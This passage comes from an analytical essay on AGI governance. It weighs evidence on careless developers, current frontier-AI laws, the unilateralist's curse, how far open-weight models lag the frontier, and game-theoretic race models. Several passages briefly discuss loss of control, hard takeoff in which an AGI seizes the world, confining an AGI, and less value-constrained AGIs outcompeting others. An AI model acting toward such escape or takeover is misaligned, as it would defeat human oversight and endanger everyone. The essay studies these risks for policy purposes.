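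Other proposals would still make sense if every developer were careful. Review boards would be useful because careful people misjudge their own work, and Wilson's panel of experts could tell them about dangers they had missed. Two careful governments might still distrust each other and want proof that the other was keeping its promises. Scherer's certificates would help buyers who cannot judge a system for themselves. Good test results could still mislead the developers Bostrom describes. Hibbard's concern about whose interests the machines serve would also remain, since a company can build a safe system that benefits mainly its owners.

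Money for safety research might even do more good if developers were careful, because they would use the results. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a proposal by McGinnis that governments should fund such research instead of regulating AGI, and one by Legg for an organisation that would back promising teams and drop those that made no progress. They themselves suggested inexpensive, easy-to-install software for confining an AGI. It was meant for a team that produces AGI unexpectedly and has never invested in security, and which therefore needs tools more than policing.

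Unlike measures that give developers knowledge, assurance or a second opinion, measures that force them to stop generally depend on the assumption that some developers will be careless. These forceful measures are also the most expensive and intrusive, so they need the best evidence about developers, but this literature contained hardly any.

### Baum's case against treating researchers as adversaries

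In 2017, the year of his first survey, Baum also published *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which criticised how others were trying to influence AI researchers. He distinguished extrinsic measures, which use constraints or incentives to make researchers build beneficial AI whether or not they want to, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want to. Earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures. Baum considered intrinsic ones at least as important, partly because they can determine whether the extrinsic ones work.

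He did not think that researchers were already careful enough. The paper describes a field focused on making AI more capable, with little regard for its effects on society, but he thought this could change. Researchers who feel that outsiders treat them as adversaries may reject the whole subject of safety, so a rule meant to make them more careful can make them less careful.

Sotala and Yampolskiy had also warned that regulation might fail if developers followed only the letter of the law, thought the fears overblown and privately regarded the rules as "annoying hindrances". Advocates of safety might therefore need to persuade not only governments but also the much larger group of people who do the work. Baum proposed studying the social psychology of AI research communities, including their norms and how people talk to them about risk. On this approach, a respected colleague who presents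 safety as part of good engineering may achieve more than a stranger who calls the work a menace.

GovAI's 2023 survey of experts gives some support to his view of researchers. Respondents from AGI companies agreed with the proposed safety practices more strongly than academics did, which is hard to reconcile with an industry hostile to safety. But people can endorse a practice in a questionnaire without following it. His paper also had no measurements of AI researchers becoming less careful after outsiders criticised them, and it called for research into their communities, about which little was known.

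The case for outside rules starts from the fact that persuasion does not reach everyone. Hughes would add that outsiders cannot tell whether persuasion has worked unless someone is allowed to inspect the results. Even developers with good intentions face the same incentives as before. An engineer who cares about safety may not be the person who chooses the release date, and a company that would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe has a financial reason to spend too little on protection. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman designed their race model to show that competition adds to the pressure.

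Baum's argument therefore supports writing rules with developers' help and without insulting them, but it is a weak argument for having no rules. It was probably stronger in 2017, when the known field consisted largely of small teams and university laboratories, where professional norms have a lot of influence. Such norms have less influence on a board that has to weigh a month's delay against revenue. A company's staff still matter because they are the ones who notice problems, and a reporting rule will achieve little if they regard it as a nuisance.

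### What current laws and agreements presuppose

The measures now in force or on the way assume less about developers than the early proposals did. Three are American state laws, in California and New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and in Illinois, where the law requires audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported its first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). In the European Union, companies can show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice published in 2025.

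| Measure | Main requirements | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Large developers of the most advanced models, with annual revenue above $500 million |
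| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Large developers of the most advanced models |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Safety framework, risk assessment, outside evaluation with some exceptions | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |

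SB 53 mainly targets secretive developers. It requires large companies to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A company can follow a weak framework and still take too little care, so the law relies on public scrutiny to produce better ones. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Finally, it protects whistleblowers, as Joy would have wanted, on the assumption that a company may hide a danger that one of its employees is willing to reveal.

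New York's law rests on much the same assumption and gives developers less time to report an incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. A fine of this size can punish a missed deadline, but it would hardly deter a company that had decided to put speed ahead of safety. The law is better suited to developers who mean to comply, or who fear the publicity more than the fine.

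Illinois addresses the lack of independent checks on developers by requiring audits, though the first is not due until 2028. A company may be candid about its precautions and still be wrong about how well they work. Publishing the precautions will not by itself reveal the mistake, but an independent auditor may find it. Audits would therefore be useful even if every developer were careful, as review boards would be, for the same reason.

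The EU Code comes closest to assuming that developers may be careless. A signatory must decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable and must not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. This promise would have little point if companies could always be relied on to stop. But each company sets its own level, within the Code's general requirements, so one that sincerely underestimates the danger can set it too high. Outside evaluation is a partial safeguard, but the Code allows exceptions, for instance when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

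The White House accord assumes that developers have not been audited but are willing to cooperate. Signatories can refuse to cooperate without breaking a law. They must hire auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may at first have no common standard for judging the developers.

All five measures leave out most of the small projects in the 2020 survey. That is reasonable if those projects have almost no chance of building AGI, and it spares a five-person team the cost of complying with rules written for companies worth billions. The revenue limits are harder to defend, because a laboratory with rich investors could spend billions on training, sell nothing, and escape the heaviest duties in California and New York however capable its model was. Limits based on computing become less reliable as training methods improve,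 because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a model among the most capable may fall below the limit.

Coverage also has geographic gaps. Of the seven companies that led Artificial Analysis's ranking in September 2026, the accord covers five, if SpaceX's signature counts for SpaceXAI. The other two, Moonshot and Z.AI, are Chinese. State laws may apply to a foreign company that does business in the state, but an American attorney general would struggle to inspect a laboratory in Beijing.

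The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the secret military programmes that Hughes feared most. A rogue group would not publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Finding such a group would require something like the surveillance that Hughes, Shulman and Dewey proposed, and none of the five measures provides for that.

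## Whether one careless developer is enough to cause catastrophe

The claim that some AGI developers are careless is alarming only if a few of them, or even one, could do damage that the careful ones could not prevent. Some restaurants are careless about hygiene too, but the harm each can do is limited.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a solution has to make most AGIs safe, perhaps nearly all, or else stop the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm. They say people often forget that making only some AGIs safe is not enough. One reason is that an AGI might be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so a single unsafe design could spread quickly. Their wording allows that others might contain a careless developer, and much of the disagreement is about how often that would happen.

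### The chance that at least one developer is careless

Suppose there are n developers, and each is careless with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are careful is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is careless is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 10%, the chance that at least one developer is careless is 27% for three developers, 61% for nine and over 99.9% for 72, the number of projects in the 2020 survey. Even if p fell to 1%, the chance for 72 developers would be 52%. Reducing that to 10% would require a p of about 0.15%. This may be why early writers felt able to assume that some developers would be careless without identifying any.

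But developers are probably not independent, because they hire from one another, use similar training methods and face similar competitive pressure. If they all share the same habits, so that either all are careless or none are, the chance that at least one is careless stays at 10% however many there are. Although that chance is smaller, the situation would be worse, because no careful developer would be left to contain the others. Real developers are presumably somewhere in between. If nine developers were equally likely to share all their habits or to be fully independent, the chance of at least one careless developer would be about 36%.

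The formula also covers only carelessness, and a careless developer may not cause a catastrophe. Let r be the probability that a careless developer does cause one, meaning that it builds something dangerous enough and nobody stops it. If these outcomes are independent too, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ. With p at 10%, 72 weak projects with an r of 1% produce a risk of 7%, while nine strong ones with an r of 50% produce 37%. These values of r are invented, but they show why a few strong projects can pose more risk than many weak ones.

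### The unilateralist's curse

A group can produce a similar result even if none of its members is careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take some step alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the step's value. If the step is harmful, the member who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to take it.

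Four developers might each have to decide whether to release a system that would in fact leave the world $1 trillion worse off. They might estimate its net value at −$2.2 trillion, −$1.5 trillion, −$0.7 trillion and +$0.4 trillion. The average of these estimates is exactly right, and a vote would go three to one against release. But the fourth developer expects a net benefit, so it releases the system. That developer may have run every test the others ran and given no thought to profit.

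In the general model, each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. Using 16% as p in the formula for at least one careless developer, the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four agents and 79% with nine. Making the estimates more accurate by halving the standard deviation cuts the chance with four agents from 50% to 9%. This is a good argument for research into the size of the risk, even among developers who are already conscientious.

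The clearest historical example that Bostrom and colleagues give is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have released rabbits into the wild. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Auctions have the same structure. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders therefore bid lower. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar restraint for developers, who should ask before acting alone what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has declined to take it. In one version of their model, when two agents can each act alone, each should act only if it estimates the action's value at above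 0.54, instead of above 0. With four agents, the threshold is about 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw of collective action in general, when agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid it. That is true in the model, but in practice the developer most confident that the others are wrong would have to doubt his own judgment, and he is probably the hardest to convince. Developers could also share their data and reasoning, though Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people often still disagree after a full discussion.

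The curse is not a general argument against acting alone. When a step is beneficial, it helps if many people can take it, because someone probably will even if others are too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action as good on the whole. The opposite problem arises when any one member can block a decision, as with the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Requiring every developer's consent to build AGI would in effect leave the decision to the most pessimistic developer, who might be wrong.

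In their model, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it. This fits AGI badly, because the value of building AGI depends heavily on who builds it and how. A developer that underestimates the danger is more likely to go ahead and is also likely to take fewer precautions. The model therefore probably understates the problem, at least where developers' errors are independent. If they all rely on the same evidence and make the same mistake, adding developers changes little.

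### Projects too weak to be dangerous

The objection that most projects will never build anything dangerous, however careless they are, is more convincing for a hobbyist who hopes to create AGI from scratch than for companies just behind the leaders, because followers can get by with less computing power. In the data behind Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used roughly a tenth of the computing to train, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi's estimated training computing is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

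A tenth of GPT-5's computing is still far more than a hobbyist can afford, but small groups no longer have to train their own models. Moonshot and several other companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. A five-person team can therefore start with a model close to last year's best and work on making it more autonomous or removing its restrictions.

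This does not make every such team dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that even the best systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. The objection about weak projects therefore holds until someone releases the weights of a model that could cause a catastrophe. After that, a project's own ability to train models would matter much less.

### How far followers trail the leaders

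A careless developer that can build dangerous AI might do little harm if a careful one reached the same capabilities much earlier. Most of the evidence on how long leads last compares open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

The best open-weight models trail closed models by a few months in general capability. Edwards and Emberson compared the best open-weight model with the record of closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found an average lag of four months. They counted an open model as having caught up if the closed one was not significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher raised the lag to six months. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

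The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), are similar, although they are based on a different index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models since 2024 had trailed by roughly two to six months at launch, so there is little sign that closed models' lead is growing.

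Government testers have looked closely at hacking ability, where a careless release could do harm soon. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, released that June, roughly matched a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and one from six months earlier overall. By October, GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index, and Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag at six to seven months. This estimate may differ from AISI's because the tests differ, rather than because the lag changed.

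The true lag is probably somewhat longer than most of these figures. Companies do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI, using its own software test, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

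When progress is fast, a short lag can also mean a large difference in ability, so a lead of a few months can be a real advantage while it lasts. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and earned 21% of the available points on a CAISI test of writing software exploits, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

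These studies indicate how soon a careless follower could reach a dangerous level after a leader did. On current evidence, that is usually within about half a year, and within a year even on the tests that are hardest for open-weight models. None of the studies measures how careful the followers are, and a company in fifth place may be more cautious than the one in first.

### What a careful leader could do with its lead

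AISI describes the lag as preparation time. People with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The lag is long enough only if they can finish the fixes within it. If defenders need six months and the lag is four, they will be exposed for two months. The leading developer also loses some of its lead whenever it pauses development to work on safety, unless its rivals pause too.

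Open-weight models can help defenders as well as attackers. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

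Events in the autumn of 2026 gave each of them some support. After a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. His best guess was that work to fix the internet had sped up in response, and he took reports of overstretched responders as a sign that the system was working. But fixes can also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Papadatos seems to be right about speed, at least where updates are slow to reach users.

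Hacking is only a partial guide to what would happen if a developer lost control of an AGI. Much would depend on how fast AGI gained power. In what Sotala and Yampolskiy call a hard takeoff, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. If the takeoff were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive. A careful leader could then use its AGI to restrain later ones, one of Dewey's options. But a careless developer that built AGI first would have the same advantage, and there would be little time to correct anyone's mistakes.

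In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep responding. One careless developer would then be less likely to cause a catastrophe alone, because others could see the trouble and act. But there would also be more AGIs to watch, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument that the AGIs least constrained by respect for human values might outcompete the rest.

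Releasing a model's weights weakens most of the defences a careful leader could rely on. A company that finds a danger in a closed model can restrict or withdraw it, but AISI points out that nobody can recall a released model once people have copied it, and that users can remove its safeguards. Safety then depends on the care of everyone who downloads the model, rather than a handful of developers. If 1,000 users each had an independent 0.1% chance of using it recklessly, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

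The decision to release a model's weights is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. When several companies have models of similar ability, the one least worried about the consequences can decide for all of them. That company may have good reasons. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights, and for most models released so far those benefits may well outweigh the harm. But if a model could cause a catastrophe, releasing it because of an honest mistake about that balance would be as hard to reverse as releasing it recklessly.

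## How competition could lead developers to cut safety

A developer that understands the danger of AGI and wants to avoid it may still take too little care if it fears a rival will finish first. Shulman and Dewey have raised this worry, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of it in *Racing to the precipice*. They assumed the first true AI would be so powerful that finishing first would matter a great deal, and asked how much safety competing teams would give up for speed.

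### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Four quantities describe the race:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and µ, all equally likely.
- Safety (s) is the only thing a team chooses. It runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The weight of capability (µ) is the highest capability a team can have. When µ is large, differences in skill matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. When µ is small, cutting corners can easily decide the race.
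- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety it adds. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

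Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three cases, which differ in what teams know about capabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two teams in the same position will choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains ε × es/µ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

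s = µ/(2e),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, there would be no disaster and each could expect 0.5. But that outcome is unstable, because a team whose rival chooses total safety does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning to 67% and its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival then has a reason to lower its safety too, and both continue until they reach 0.5. With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of s = µ/(en).

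When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise, while strong teams can be more careful. The most capable team still wins, so the danger is greatest when all the teams are weak.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety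 level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. These are the results for a few values:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
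| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so the table shows only whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. Lower enmity and a greater weight of capability always reduce it. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because a larger field is more likely to contain a team strong enough to be careful and still win. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

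Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, ignorant teams take every precaution, while fully informed ones run a 42% risk. A team that cannot tell whether the race is close has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is just behind. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other factors, as the second and third rows show.

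The leading companies of 2026 most closely match the case in which everyone's capability is known, because outside testers publish rankings of their AI systems. The companies are also close together, with the top two one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index in July. The race model predicts the least safety when capabilities are public and the lead is tiny, although its units of capability are not index points.

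### Carelessness without careless people

Every team in the model knows the risk exactly and considers a disaster at least as bad as any other outcome. They still give up safety, and in the two-team example they end up worse off by their own standards. The model therefore gives a reason to expect careless developers without assuming that anyone is careless by character. It also explains why they would continue unless something restrained them, which much of the early policy literature took for granted.

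If this is right, replacing a reckless chief executive with a cautious one may achieve little. In the example with µ = 1 and e = 1, if one team secretly switches to total safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. Baum's hope of persuading researchers to want safe AI also looks weaker, because these teams already want it. Persuasion could still reduce enmity, which is partly an attitude, because a team that thinks a rival's AI would serve humanity nearly as well as its own has little reason to risk disaster in order to win.

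The model shows only that competition could have this effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race for at least five rounds. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

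In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival's previous move had been unsafe. In the fullest analysis of 338 participants, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those in front. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but they found neither effect.

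These results fit the idea that situations make people careless, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of rivals' moves and race position only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant faced a competitor, so the experiment could not show how people would behave without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AGI disaster would hurt everyone. People who started with an unsafe move were also more likely to play unsafe later, which suggests that character had some influence.

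### Races without a single winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win and that only its AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both assumptions. They write k for capability minus safety and give state i, competing with state j, a chance of winning equal to

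exp(mkᵢ) / (exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)).

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and 99% when m = 50. When m is low, luck plays a large part and a state gains little by cutting corners on safety, so races with a higher m are usually more dangerous.

The warning that information raises the danger also depends heavily on an assumption about how far a small lead settles the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publicly known capabilities are more dangerous than privately known ones only when small leads are decisive, which in the example they plot means m above about 6. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues still find that states are at least as safe when they know nothing about their own capability as when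 they know it, but no policy could keep a leading company that ignorant.

The risk of disaster is higher when the loser of the race can also cause one. In a separate version of the model, overall safety depends on both states' precautions, and risk rises as the loser's precautions count for more. Each state's precautions slow only its own progress, while its rival shares the safety benefit. AGI may well be like this, since a company that comes second can still release a dangerous system.

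*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models mostly study races in which the winner takes everything, although several advanced AI systems may coexist. In the two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The smaller W is, the less a country gains by accepting extra risk to win, and if W is small, self-interest alone could lead both countries to a moratorium. Companies could also agree to share very large profits widely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study this kind of agreement, known as a windfall clause. In that model's terms, a rival's success would then harm the other teams less, so enmity would fall.

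### Waiting, learning and safer technology

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, precautions only set a team back in the race, and each team chooses them once, with no chance to learn. Real developers can wait until they understand a system better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A trailing state that is moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind takes the risk of deploying early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a tie between fully informed teams is the most dangerous position.

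Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making the technology safer can fail to reduce the risk of disaster, or even increase it. Suppose that deploying a system carries a 20% risk of disaster, and two states are both holding off because of it. If researchers halve the risk, and one state decides that 10% is acceptable and deploys the system, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%. This effect appears when competitors are holding back from the riskiest versions, so it is not an argument against safety research on systems that companies will release anyway.

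*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but can also lead them to wait and learn from the problems a rival has after deploying first. Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar. This seems true of the leading developers, whose main products are all language models.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate of the harm racing might do. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates over time, so developers who go slower know more about safety when they reach each level of capability. When three companies race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much computing power each company puts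 into making AI more capable lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and calls his calculation illustrative. His account of why companies race is more useful. Each company wants the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan removes these two causes one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the results. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the prize's share falls to 44%.

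Gan also finds that if every company published its technical findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. This doesn't contradict what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information, because the two findings concern different kinds of openness. Knowing that a rival is slightly ahead gives a company a reason to hurry, whereas receiving the rival's methods removes the gap. Gan notes that real publication is late and incomplete. It would also pass the methods to foreign rivals.

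### Rivals who meet again

In the original model, each team chooses once and never deals with its rivals again. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race repeatedly and copy whichever strategy does best. Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast (s now stands for speed), but with probability p they lose everything they have gained.

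When the race is short and the final prize outweighs the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on p, the probability that an unsafe developer loses its proceeds. If everyone is unsafe, they all earn s times as fast but risk that loss, so universal safety is better for them when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads by itself only when p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because unsafe developers take the whole prize whenever they meet a safe one. If cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps between them, where developers would all be better off safe but drift towards being unsafe. It is unnecessary above 78% and harmful below 33%.

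That last result should not be applied to AGI, because the loss in these calculations is what developers stand to gain from the race. Han and colleagues report the same thresholds when the participants share the setback. A 30% risk of losing a company's profits may be worth taking for faster progress, but not a 30% risk of killing everyone. The results for long races are more relevant. When developers earn more along the way than from the final prize, safe and reciprocating strategies take over unless the risk and the chance of being caught are both low.

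Even two firms that care only about profit may show restraint if they deal with each other repeatedly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, the safe level of capability rises steadily, and once the leading firm goes beyond it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

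If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A greater danger can therefore make firms more careful if they recognise it. But a firm that sincerely thinks the danger is small will act as though it were, and one such firm may be enough to start a race. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh treat the pace of safety research as fixed, although a real company could speed it up by spending more.

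### Promises and rules

In the two-team example, restraint that one team keeps secret lowers the risk of disaster only a little, but a promise of restraint that the rival believes lowers it much more. If one team commits to total safety before the other chooses its safety level, the other does best to choose about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The careful team's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, even though it now wins only a third of the time. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper about firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety.

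They also find that beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each would lose on average by building AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation but still invest billions. Their reasoning may be sincere, but it is also convenient for them, and the model offers no way to distinguish a company that is trapped in the race from one that only claims to be.

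Gan is less hopeful about one company acting alone. In his calculations, when one company adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a common rule would. He applies the same analysis to the White House accord of September 2026. Its audits may improve safety, but it sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much from hurrying. Even if every company had to put a quarter of its computing into safety, the chance of catastrophe in his main scenario would fall only from 75% to 54%.

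*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, a low safety requirement for the second company leads the general developer to invest less, and the product ends up less safe than it would be with no regulation. In other cases, suitable minimum requirements make the product safer and both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Companies in that position should want regulation, which weakens the assumption that all developers would resist it.

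### Links between projects

Models of this kind treat developers as separate rivals, and Fitzgerald and colleagues doubted that this described the field in 2020. They listed many links between the projects they surveyed. DeepMind and OpenAI collaborated on safety research. Marcus Hutter, who led the AIXI project, was on leave at DeepMind. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and two Chinese projects belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Six of the nine projects with a presence in China also involved the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues took these links as a sign of a community working at least partly towards common goals, "not competing against each other".

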